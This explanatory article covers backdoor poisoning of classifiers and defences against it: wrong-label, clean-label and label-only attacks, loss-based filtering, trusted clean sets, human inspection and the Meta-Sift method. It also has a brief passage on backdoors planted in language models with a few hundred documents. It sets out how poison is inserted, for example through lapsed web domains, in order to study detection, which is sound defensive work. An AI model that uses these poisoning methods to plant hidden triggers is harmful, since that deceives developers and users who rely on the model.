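# Detecting backdoor poisoning by checking training labels and by using model-explanation tools

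## What a backdoor is and what a defender can inspect

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. For example, a street-sign reader with a backdoor might recognise ordinary stop signs correctly but report a speed limit whenever a stop sign has a yellow sticker on it. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning the training data, which means adding doctored examples to it. A defender has to find those examples, or their effect on the trained model, usually without knowing what the trigger looks like. Most of the research is on image classifiers, where the basic ideas are also easiest to see.

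### Training and loss

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as cats and dogs. Its builders train it on examples instead of writing rules. Each example is an input paired with a label that names its class. The classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each input, it returns a probability for every class, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions fit the labels.

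The measure of fit is the loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the label an example carries. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy. Write pₖ for the probability the model gives to class k, and let yₖ be 1 for the class on the label and 0 for every other class. Then

L = −Σₖ yₖ ln pₖ = −ln p(label)

Suppose a model looks at a photograph and assigns a probability of 0.70 to "cat", 0.25 to "dog" and 0.05 to "truck". If the photograph is labeled "cat", the loss is −ln 0.70, about 0.36. If it is labeled "truck" instead, the loss is −ln 0.05, about 3.0. A high loss shows that the model and the label disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

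Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average loss over the whole training set. After each small random batch, it shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Examples the model gets wrong affect these shifts more than examples it already gets right. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) makes this difference central to its account of poisoning. With cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the labelled class's raw score has size 1 − p(label), which for the photograph above is 0.30 when the label is "cat" and 0.95 when it is "truck". A few badly fitting examples can therefore affect training more than their number suggests.

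### The standard attack

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack that most later work starts from. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a bright pixel in the corner of the image, and a target label, which the model should output when the trigger is present. The attacker then copies some training images, stamps the trigger on the copies and changes their labels to the target label. These copies are mixed into the training set, and the model is trained as usual.

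The training loss is now the sum of two parts, one from the clean examples and one from the poisoned ones. The model lowers the clean part by learning to recognise digits, signs or animals. That skill does not help with a handwritten 7 labelled "1", because the image still looks like a 7. The poisoned images all contain the trigger, so learning to link the trigger to the target label lowers their loss quickly. The link barely affects the loss on the clean images, which do not contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner they used for the trigger was always dark in the original digits.

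The researchers ran the single-pixel attack on handwritten digits for all 90 pairs of true digit and target digit. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network. On triggered images, the network gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time. A second experiment used photographs of US traffic signs, and networks with a backdoor classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

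In an ordinary accuracy test, developers hold back part of their data, train the model on the rest, and count how often it is right on the held-back part. This test misses a backdoor if no held-back image contains the trigger. A test with triggered images would expose the backdoor, but the defender would need to know the trigger to build one. Poisoning meant to ruin a model's performance in general is easier to notice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, observes that it usually shows up in standard performance measures.

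In the traffic-sign experiments, with a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A developer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious, though such a drop has many innocent explanations and there was no comparable clue in the digit experiments.

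The strength of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target label. For example, if the target label is "bird" and two of ten test photographs show birds, the rate is measured on the other eight, because "bird" is already the right answer for those two. If the model labels six of the eight as birds when the trigger is added, the attack success rate is 6/8, or 75%. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does not exclude images of the target class, so under it a perfect model with no backdoor would score 20% on these ten photographs.

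### Wrong labels, correct labels and labels alone

The attack of Gu and colleagues uses wrong-label poisoning, often called dirty-label poisoning, in which the planted examples contain the trigger and have the target label but belong to another class. A typical example is a picture of a stop sign with a sticker on it, labeled "speed limit". Anyone who looks at the picture and the label together can see that the label is wrong.

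In correct-label poisoning, often called clean-label or label-consistent poisoning, the labels look right to a person, so a defender can't find the poisoned images by looking for wrong labels. Turner and colleagues added photographs of birds, labelled "bird", to the training data. Each had a small pattern in the corner and was altered slightly to make the bird harder for a model to recognise, so that the model would rely on the pattern.

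In label-only poisoning, the attacker changes labels but leaves every input untouched. For example, an unaltered photograph of a truck might be labelled "deer". Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) show in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that this can create a backdoor even though the training images never show the trigger. They first train a separate model on images stamped with the trigger and record how its parameters change. Next they search for labels that, attached to the clean images, would change the parameters in nearly the same way. Finally they change the labels for which the search most strongly favours a wrong class, which need not be the target label. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing 1,000 labels (2%) produced an attack success rate of 99.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.8 points. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes another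 label-only attack, in which the attacker can falsify labels but cannot add examples.

The evidence available to a defender depends on the type of poisoning. Checking labels can reveal evidence of wrong-label and label-only poisoning, but much less of correct-label poisoning. Searching the training images for a trigger does not work against label-only poisoning. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most of the attacks in those papers' experiments were wrong-label attacks.

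### How outsiders supply data and labels

In the original attack, the attacker was a contractor whom the user had hired to train the model, and who could alter the training settings as well as the data. Later work mostly assumes a weaker attacker who can only contribute data or labels, which can be done in several ordinary ways.

Poisoned images can enter training data through the web. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60. They knew of no real attack on such a collection at the time, and six of the ten collections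 they examined have since adopted a check that downloaded files match the originals. Definitions of "clean-label" differ, and NIST applies the term when the attacker does not control the labels. This attack meets NIST's definition because the buyer of a lapsed domain cannot change the captions, but a new image under an old caption may be plainly mislabelled, and a label check could catch it.

An attacker may need to poison very little training text to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted one in language models of very different sizes with 250 documents. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. According to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic found that a backdoor planted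 by poisoning 0.1% of the initial training text could survive later training on clean data.

Labels can also come from people the developer doesn't know. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labeled the 14 million images of ImageNet, and honest workers make enough mistakes that a dishonest group's false labels would be harder to notice. Developers also let one model, the teacher, label data for another, the student. Jha and colleagues passed a backdoor from teacher to student by adapting their label-only method to this setting, which had seemed safe. When they trained a teacher with an ordinary backdoor, it worked 99.8% of the time in the teacher but only 0.2% of the time in a student trained on clean images with the teacher's labels.

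### Where a defender can look

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) distinguishes three points at which a defender can intervene.

| Point of inspection | What the defender may hold | What the defender tries to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, before the final training run | All examples and labels, perhaps a trusted set and a public encoder | Which examples are poison |
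| The trained model | Its parameters, or only its answers, with some clean inputs | Whether the model has a backdoor |
| Inputs at prediction time | One input and the model's answer to it | Whether this input carries a trigger |

The training data give a defender the most to inspect, because only they pair each input with a label that might be wrong. A defender may also have a trusted set, a small set of examples known or believed to be free of poison. The defender can train a classifier on this set and compute its loss on every other example. Turner and colleagues found some of the poison in a wrong-label attack this way. A defender might also use a frozen encoder, a network trained elsewhere that turns each input into a list of numbers and is never fitted to the labels under inspection. These lists make up a feature space in which similar inputs lie close together, so a truck labelled "deer"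 should be near other trucks.

A defender cannot fully rely on either aid. Abad and colleagues call a trusted set a standard assumption in the literature, but also criticise many defences as unrealistic for needing clean training data. A public encoder may itself contain a backdoor. Gu and colleagues kept the feature-extracting layers of a poisoned US traffic-sign network and retrained the remaining layers on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

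A defender who has the trained model can search for a pattern that reliably forces one answer, look for unusual activity inside the network, or draw a heatmap, which shows how much each part of an input counted towards a prediction. At prediction time, the defender has no label to inspect, and any check must be fast enough not to delay the system.

What a defender can inspect often depends on how they got the model. Someone who buys a finished model never sees the training set, while someone who sends data to an online training service can inspect the data but may never see the parameters. Abad and colleagues also count the training run as a stage for defence, as does *TimeGuard* (2026), because a defender can try to limit the influence of suspect examples while the model learns. By Abad and colleagues' count, nearly 60% of published defences act after training and fewer than 5% before it.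 The lower figure understates the work on training data, because they class at least one well-known data filter, Spectral Signatures, as acting during training.

### Measuring a filter

A filter for training data gives each example a suspicion score, and the defender deletes the examples with the highest scores. Recall is the share of all poisoned examples that are deleted, and precision is the share of deleted examples that are poisoned. Both depend on how many examples the defender deletes. Suppose that two of ten training examples are poisoned and that the filter ranks them first and fourth. Deleting only the top example gives 100% precision and 50% recall, while deleting the top four gives 50% precision and 100% recall.

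| Examples flagged | Poison among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 100% | 20% |

Two other measures, AUROC and AUPRC, summarise the whole ranking without a stopping point. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. Here, two poisoned and eight clean examples make 16 pairs. The first poisoned example ranks above all eight clean ones and the second ranks above six, so AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. A random ranking would average 0.5. AUPRC summarises precision as recall rises. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each rank where a poisoned example appears, which gives (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. For a random ranking of a large set, AUPRC is close to the share of poisoned examples in the data.

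AUROC and AUPRC can differ widely when poison is rare. Suppose 100 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, and a filter ranks 1,000 clean examples as more suspicious than all the poison and the remaining clean examples as less suspicious. Its AUROC is 0.98, which looks excellent, but its AUPRC is about 0.05. To remove all the poison, the defender must delete 1,100 examples, 1,000 of them clean. Guo and colleagues judge detectors by the share of poison caught and the share of clean examples left alone, both of which should be close to 1. This filter scores 1 and 0.98 on those measures, even though most of the examples it flags are clean.

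## Why a wrong label exposes a poisoned example

Wrong-label poisoning creates a mismatch between a picture and its label that a filter can measure. Suppose an attacker takes a photograph of a truck, stamps a small black-and-white square in one corner and labels the result "bird". CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 by 32 pixels, so a three-by-three square covers only 9 of the 1,024 pixels, and the rest still show a truck. A model that hasn't learned to link the square with birds will treat the picture as an ordinary truck. It might give "truck" a probability of 0.98 and "bird" a probability of 0.001. The loss on the label "bird" is then −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, compared with about 0.02 if the label were "truck".

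This only works if the model has not learned the trigger. A model trained on the poisoned data gives "bird" a high probability when the square is present, so its loss on the poisoned examples is much less informative.

The defender also has to compare the picture with the label, because either one alone can look normal. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) worked with photographs of faces, each labeled with a person's name. They judged that counting labels would not reveal the examples that poisoning adds to one class, because some people already had far more photographs than others. They also tried a check that ignored the labels, deleting the 5% of training images farthest from the average image. It removed none of the poison in either attack they tested. This was a crude test, since pixel distance is a poor measure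 of what a picture shows. Still, a face with glasses added is an ordinary picture, so the clearest sign of tampering is the wrong name.

How strongly a wrong label conflicts with its image depends on the two classes. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, used a frozen encoder to find the nearest neighbours of each CIFAR-10 image. They counted a dog as ordinary under the label "cat" if at least half of its neighbours were cats. Of the 5,000 dogs, 265 met this test, while no truck met the equivalent test for the label "deer". An attacker who wants a model to mistake dogs for cats can therefore choose some images whose wrong labels barely stand out.

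### Why the standard attack needs the conflict

The model also learns the trigger because of this conflict. In training, each example pushes up the score of its label with strength 1 − p(label), which is 0.999 for the truck labelled "bird". The trucks, ships and dogs that the attacker labelled "bird" share little except the square, so the model lowers their loss by linking the square to "bird".

If the attacker instead stamps the square on a real bird and keeps the label "bird", a model that can already recognise birds might give this label a probability of 0.98 without using the square. The push is then only 0.02, about a fiftieth as large, and part of it goes towards recognising the bird better. Training on this image therefore does little to teach the model the trigger.

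This is a case of a more general effect called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) analyses a simplified class in which one feature appears in every example and another in only some. Either feature is enough to identify the class, but the common feature slows the learning of the rare one. In a set of bird photographs, the common feature would be the bird and the rare one the trigger. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a small demonstration with a network that separates two groups of points on a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that horizontal position alone could separate the groups, the network did not use vertical position. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, offer the same explanation for text. If the words already fit the target label, the model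 is less likely to associate the trigger with that label.

In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, the 2018 version of their paper, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry tested the argument on CIFAR-10. They stamped the square only on images that already belonged to the target class and kept the correct labels. They used each of the ten classes as the target in turn and poisoned 20, 75, 300, 1,250 or all 5,000 of its images. Even with 1,250 poisoned images, a quarter of the class, only one of the ten targets had an attack success rate above 50%. When they reproduced the standard attack, which uses wrong labels, about 75 images were enough to plant a backdoor.

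Two other results from the same work support this explanation. The correct-label attack became much stronger when the researchers altered the images to make them harder to classify. When they poisoned all 5,000 images of a class, the trigger was no longer rare, and the model relied on it entirely and misclassified ordinary images of that class.

But some triggers don't need a wrong label. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a faint checkerboard pattern over the whole image and reached a 95.72% attack success rate with only 20 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images.

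### The filtering experiment

Turner and colleagues also tested how easily a defender could find the wrong labels. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean CIFAR-10 images, which represented images that someone had inspected thoroughly or obtained from a trusted source. They then poisoned 100 of the 50,000 training images and used the classifier to compute the probability of each image's label.

The classifier gave the labels of most poisoned images a probability close to zero. The researchers looked through the 300 images with the lowest probabilities and found more than 20 of the 100 poisoned ones, which were clearly mislabelled. The 2019 version uses loss instead, which gives the same ranking.

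The table compares this result with the result expected from 300 images picked at random. One image in 500 was poisoned, so a random sample of 300 would contain 0.6 poisoned images on average.

| | 300 random images | 300 images with the lowest label probability |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images found | 0.6 on average | just over 20 |
| Precision | 0.2% | about 7% |
| Recall | 0.6% | just over 20% |
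| Poisoned images left in the data | more than 99 | nearly 80 |

The filter did over 30 times better than chance, but about 93% of the images it flagged were clean. It also missed most of the poisoned images. Some of these misses were unavoidable because the standard attack picks its images at random, so about ten of the 100 poisoned images probably belonged to the target class already and had correct labels.

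### Why most of the flagged images were clean

The researchers do not explain why so many clean images ranked as suspicious, but a likely reason is that the trusted set contained only about 100 images per class. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, trained a different network on 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, and it misclassified 46% of the test images. With all 50,000 labels, the same network misclassified about 6%.

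If the classifier in the filtering experiment was about as weak as the first of these, it would have been wrong about some 23,000 of the 49,900 clean images. Many of those mistakes would have been mild, with the correct label still getting a fair share of the probability. But about 280 confident mistakes, or one clean image in 180, were enough to fill the rest of the list. For example, an aeroplane photographed from directly below may not resemble any of the 100 or so aeroplanes the classifier has learned from, so the classifier might give the correct label almost no probability. The image would then have a high loss, as a truck with the wrong label would, and the loss could not distinguish the two.

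The problem is worse because only one image in 500 is poisoned. In a similar test with 75 poisoned images, Turner and colleagues displayed the 20 images with the highest loss, and most were clean too.

A defender can now compute the same score, −ln p(label), with a model trained on far more data. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use CLIP, a public model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, so the defender needs no trusted images. In their test on CIFAR-10, with the attack of Gu and colleagues and 5% of the data poisoned, the full defence lowered attack success from 93.8% to 0.0%. The label score was only part of that defence. The researchers also continued training the model so that it unlearned the suspicious images' labels and moved towards CLIP's predictions, instead of deleting those images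 and starting again.

### Noticing an attack and removing it

The filtering experiment shows that a defender can notice an attack without being able to remove it. Someone who inspected 30 random images from the flagged 300 would have about an 89% chance of seeing at least one poisoned image, compared with about 6% for 30 random images from the whole training set. A single wrong label might be an honest mistake, but several pictures with the same wrong label and the same square in the corner would be hard to explain as accidents. The inspector would still have to recognise the signs of poisoning, which people sometimes miss.

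Deleting the 20 or so poisoned images would leave nearly 80 others, about as many as the researchers needed to plant the backdoor. Neither version of the paper reports results from training a model on the filtered data, so it would be unsafe to assume that the deletion removes the backdoor.

An inspector who notices the attack can sometimes remove it. If they recognise the square as the trigger, they can search the whole training set for it and delete every match, even where the classifier's prediction agrees with the label. The search is much harder when the trigger is faint or varies from image to image, and it is impossible in label-only poisoning.

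A backdoor can survive even when a filter removes most of the poisoned examples. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026) added a quiet clap to 5,407 recordings used to train a system that recognises short spoken commands, and changed their labels to "left". The Spectral Signatures filter removed 70% of the poisoned recordings, leaving about 1,600, and also removed 43% of the clean ones. After retraining, the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.75% without any filter.

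The same researchers knew which recordings were poisoned, so they then removed all but a chosen number of them. A few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to sharply raise the attack's success rate. Accuracy on clean recordings stayed close to 95% throughout.

These results suggest that a defender should consider how many poisoned examples remain as well as the share removed. Souly and colleagues likewise found that attack success in language models depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples seen in training. A filter that removes 90% of the poisoned examples leaves 10 out of 100, but 500 out of 5,000.

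A filter that ranks poisoned images well does not guarantee a safe model. In one of Dey and Islam's label-only attacks, the attacker changed 1,500 labels to make the model classify dogs as cats. A filter that compared each image's label with those of its neighbours had an AUROC of 0.967. The researchers deleted the 2,728 most suspicious images and retrained the model, but the attack still succeeded 53.6% of the time, down from about 95%. A model trained on clean labels made the same mistake on 6% of the dog images containing the trigger.

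Catching more of the changed labels did not always reduce attack success by much. In another test, the attacker chose labels that would get past one of the filters. One defence caught 45.0% of the changed labels and another caught 28.4%, yet attack success on the two retrained models differed by only about two percentage points.

A filter's effect also depends on which poisoned examples it removes. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) ranks poisoned examples by how often the model forgets them during training, meaning that it classifies them as the attacker wants and later stops doing so. Removing the most-forgotten examples weakened the attack considerably, but removing the least-forgotten ones made almost no difference until about 60% of the poisoned examples were gone. A filter could therefore remove more than half of the poisoned examples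 and leave the backdoor nearly as strong.

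## Getting a trusted set of examples, and how well human inspectors do

Turner and colleagues could score labels because they had 1,024 images they assumed were clean. Many other defences start from a trusted set, for different reasons. A defender looking for poisoned images needs clean ones to compare them with. A defender checking a finished model can paste candidate patterns onto clean images and look for one that pushes them all towards the same class. Someone repairing a model needs clean images to retrain it on.

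If all the data comes from the web or an outside supplier, the defender has to pick the trusted set from the same data an attacker may have poisoned.

### How large a trusted set defences assume

Defences vary widely in how many trusted examples they need. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these sizes, although its own method also uses verified poisoned examples. A detector that looks for unusual fine-grained patterns in images needs 100 clean examples, as does MW-Net, which learns how much weight to give each training example. MNTD, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU need 1,000. De-Pois assumes that a fifth of the training data is clean, which is 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 when the trusted set is only 0.5% of the data.

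Xu and colleagues say that methods for repairing a model often assume access to about 5% of the training data. Defences for CLIP can require far more. In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used 20,000 clean images for their own defence, and either 50,000 images or 500,000 captioned images for the other defences they tested.

The time needed to check a set grows in proportion to its size, because someone has to look carefully at each example. At 30 seconds an image, 100 images take 50 minutes and 10,000 take about 83 hours.

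*Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) compares three sources of trusted data: images held back from training, images taken from the poisoned training set, and images made by a generative model. None of these is always available or safe. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) gives the example of crowdsourced video, where a developer would have to monitor the recording and uploading to get clean data. Some companies that buy machine-learning services may also be unwilling to collect clean data for the supplier.

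### What a few poisoned examples do

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured how poison in the trusted set affects five defences by testing them first with a clean set and then with a contaminated one.

| Defence and measure | Poison in the trusted set | Clean set | Contaminated set | Guessing or no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: share of poison caught | 1 of 100 (1%) | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
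| MNTD: AUROC for recognising models with a backdoor | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 0.999 | 0.628 | 0.5 |
| Neural Cleanse: attack success after repair | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
| I-BAU: attack success after repair | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net: accuracy after training on data with wrong labels | 20 of 100 (20%) | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

A single poisoned image made the frequency detector almost useless. Only the I-BAU test used less than 1% poison, although the paper's summary gives the impression that this is enough to ruin all five defences. MW-Net lost about nine points of accuracy when a fifth of its trusted set was mislabelled, but still did better than no defence.

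Zeng and colleagues also explain why I-BAU is harmed more than Neural Cleanse. Both repair a model by adding a reconstructed trigger to some of the trusted images and training the model to classify those images correctly. I-BAU adds the trigger to fewer images, so a few poisoned ones can more easily counteract this training.

The exact size of the damage is uncertain. In a later experiment in the same paper, the researchers gave the frequency detector 100 images picked at random from data that was 5% poisoned, so about five were probably poisoned. The detector caught 44.88% of the poison from Gu and colleagues' attack, compared with 3.11% when it was given one poisoned image. Against four other attacks, it caught between 0.23% and 53.42%. All these results are poor, but the 3.11% can't be taken as typical.

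Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in November 2026. Their defence repairs a backdoored CLIP model, and with 20,000 clean images it reduced attack success to 0.82%. They then added poisoned images to the clean ones.

| Poisoned images added to 20,000 clean ones | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82% |
| 1 | 19.03% |
| 2 | 68.68% |
| 5 | 83.08% |
| 20 | 98.80% |

Accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal the poisoning, staying between 60% and 61% throughout. The poisoned images all carried the target label, so they made up a larger share of that class than of the whole set. Each class had only 20 clean images, so when two poisoned images were added, they were one in eleven of the images in the target class.

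Picking images at random is therefore risky even when poison is rare. In Turner and colleagues' filtering experiment, one image in 500 was poisoned. A random sample of 100 images from that data would have about an 18% chance of including at least one poisoned image, and a sample of 1,000 about an 87% chance.

### How well people spot poison

The obvious remedy is to have people check the images. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and used a different attack to poison 100 images in each set. A different group of three annotators inspected each set. Annotators saw each image with its label and judged whether the image was clean and matched the label.

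| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poison caught | Poison missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label only | 1 | 91.67% | 8.33% |
| The image and the label | 10 | 89.2% | 10.8% |
| The image only | 5 | less than 14% | more than 86% |

The annotators also flagged 9.13% of the clean images as poisoned, so when only the image had been altered, they flagged poisoned images only slightly more often than clean ones. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would miss about 90% of the poisoned ones.

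Even the good results are not good enough for the most sensitive defences. If the attacker changed both images and labels, an annotator with the average error rates would approve about 818 clean images and 11 poisoned ones, so about 1.3% of the approved images would be poisoned. A trusted set of 100 drawn from these would have about a three in four chance of containing at least one poisoned image. If the attacker changed only the images, about 9.5% of the approved images would be poisoned, compared with 10% before inspection.

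A second annotator could catch some of the first one's misses. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only about one of the 100 poisoned images with wrong labels. But two people are likely to miss the same images, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

If poison were rarer than 10%, fewer poisoned images would be left among the approved ones. At a rate of one in 500, with the same error rates, an approved set of 100 would have about a 2% chance of containing any. But the error rates might change, because an annotator who sees a wrong label only once in 500 images gets less practice at spotting them and may stop paying attention.

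The label-only test may also overstate how well annotators perform, because the attacker changed labels at random instead of choosing images that nearly fit the wrong label, such as Dey and Islam's cat-like dogs.

Small alterations are also hard to see in CIFAR-10's tiny images. Zeng and colleagues used no other dataset in their human study and left the effect of resolution to later work.

*WaNet* (2021) reports a test in which 40 people judged whether traffic-sign images were genuine. For each type of trigger, they saw 25 original images and 25 altered copies. They were wrong at most 7.7% of the time with older triggers, such as visible patches. With the paper's own trigger, a slight warping of the image, they were wrong 28% of the time overall and on 38.6% of the altered images. The participants had been trained for the task and half of their images were altered, so their task was much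 easier than checking a real dataset.

Higher resolution does not always help people spot poisoned images. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a test in which annotators, warned about possible backdoors, had to pick the one poisoned image out of five. They did no better than chance on CIFAR-10 images or on two collections of larger images. This attack was designed to be invisible, so people might still spot other triggers in large images.

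### Why a small clean subset is easier to find

A filter that cleans a whole dataset has to find nearly all the poison without discarding too many good examples. Building a trusted set is easier. Someone picking 1,000 clean images from 50,000 can reject anything doubtful, because wrongly rejecting thousands of good images does almost no harm. Nearly all the images they pick must be clean (high precision), but they can leave out most of the clean images (very low recall).

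In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) add another reason, which is that poison takes many forms, so a defender who looks for one may miss the others. Clean examples of a class are more alike, so at least a few of them should be easier to recognise.

But a defender can't just keep the examples that an ordinary outlier detector ranks as least suspicious. Zeng and colleagues tried this with five automated methods. One measured how far each image was from the average image of its class. Another treated a low loss early in training as suspicious, because models often learn poisoned examples quickly. The others compared each image with a reconstructed typical image of its class, looked for unusual directions in feature space, or estimated each example's influence on its own loss.

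Each method picked 100 images from every CIFAR-10 class. The attack of Gu and colleagues poisoned a third of the target class, so picking at random from that class would have given 66.7% clean images. The best method reached 76%, which left 24 poisoned images in a trusted set of 1,000. That share, 2.4%, is three times the share that disabled I-BAU. Against Narcissus, a correct-label attack, the method based on reconstructed images picked only poisoned images from the target class.

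### How Meta-Sift works

Zeng and colleagues propose Meta-Sift, which relies on a clean model having a high loss on wrongly labelled poison. It searches for a split of the data where a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other.

Write D for the whole dataset, B for the part used for training, and L(θ, z) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on example z. The problem has two levels:

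Outer level: choose B to maximise Σ L(θ(B), z) over the examples outside B

Inner level: θ(B) is the model that minimises Σ L(θ, z) over the examples inside B

The inner level trains a model on B, and the outer level scores the split by the model's loss on the rest of the data. B must contain the same number of examples from each class and at least half of the data. Without the size requirement, the method could pick the poisoned part, because a model trained only on poison would also do badly on clean data. The method therefore assumes that most of the examples are clean.

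Nobody can solve this problem by trying every split. Ten examples can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways if it matters which group is used for training, and with 50,000 examples the number of splits is astronomically large. Zeng and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no choice with a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1 for each example:

Outer level: choose the weights to maximise Σᵢ (1 − vᵢ) L(θ(v), zᵢ)

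Inner level: θ(v) is the model that minimises Σᵢ vᵢ L(θ, zᵢ)

An example with a weight of 0.9 counts heavily in training but only slightly in the outer sum. Lowering the weight of a high-loss example makes the outer sum larger, so examples that conflict with the rest should end up with low weights.

Adjusting 50,000 separate weights would still be slow. The researchers use a small second network that takes an example's loss and returns its weight, so that they only have to adjust the parameters of this network. The full procedure goes as follows:

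1. Train the classifier on all the data for one pass, with every weight equal to 1.
2. Take a small batch and make a trial update to the classifier, using the current weights.
3. Use the losses of this trial classifier to adjust the weighting network.
4. Go back to the classifier as it was before the trial and update it with the new weights. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every example has been used once.
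5. Repeat the whole process with different random seeds, usually to get five pairs of classifier and weighting network.
6. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur the images, let each pair weight its own altered copies, and average the weights for each example.
7. Keep the examples with the highest average weight in each class.

The last three steps make the selection stricter, since an image has to score well with several models and under several alterations. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, one pair could select 1,550 images before including a poisoned one, and five pairs could select 5,170. Without the random alterations, five pairs could select only 280.

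When a method selects the same number of examples from every class, the defender gets examples of each, but some must come from the target class, where the poison is concentrated. The defender usually can't skip the target class because they don't know which one it is.

### Testing the claim of 100% precision

Zeng and colleagues selected 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 under each of 12 attacks and found no poison in any selection. They got the same result on traffic signs, photographs of faces and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet, leaving out attacks that didn't work on those datasets. On CIFAR-10, the selections were still clean when 40% of the target class was poisoned. A rate of 50% breaks the method's assumption that most images in the class are clean, and under the attack of Gu and colleagues, about 27 of the 100 images selected from that class were poisoned.

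The selected sets also worked in practice. After I-BAU, attack success was 10.65% with one of them, 12.58% with a set known to be clean, and 96.55% with a random set.

Meta-Sift's precision depends on how many images the defender wants. On traffic signs, it could select about 4,000 clean images when the attacker had only changed labels, but about 2,000, or 5% of the data, against the Narcissus attack. Two thousand images are enough for most defences but too few to train a good model on. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* objects that using Meta-Sift to identify the poison would require knowing how much there is, or guessing a threshold. This matters less if the defender only wants 1,000 clean images.

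The researchers also tested the method against attackers who knew how it worked and added noise to the poisoned images to raise their weights. The selections stayed clean, but the noise cut the Narcissus attack's success rate from 100% to below 10%, so this test is weak evidence. The test with Gu and colleagues' attack is more convincing because that attack still succeeded about 90% of the time.

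Zhang and colleagues found that Meta-Sift did not reach its claimed 100% precision in transfer learning, where a developer trains only a small classifier on top of an encoder trained elsewhere. They poisoned 10% to 30% of one traffic-sign class with a trigger blended into the images, and selected the safest 1% of each class.

| Share of target class poisoned | Images selected from that class | Poisoned images among them | Expected from a random choice |
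|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 15% | 26 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 28 | 9 | 5.6 |
| 25% | 30 | 16 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 32 | 9 | 9.6 |

Overall, 39 of the 141 selected images were poisoned, while a random choice would have included about 29. Zeng and colleagues had trained the whole network, so the failure may come from the change of setting rather than the idea behind the method. Still, a method that picked only clean images in one setting may not do so in another.

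### Newer ways of selecting clean data

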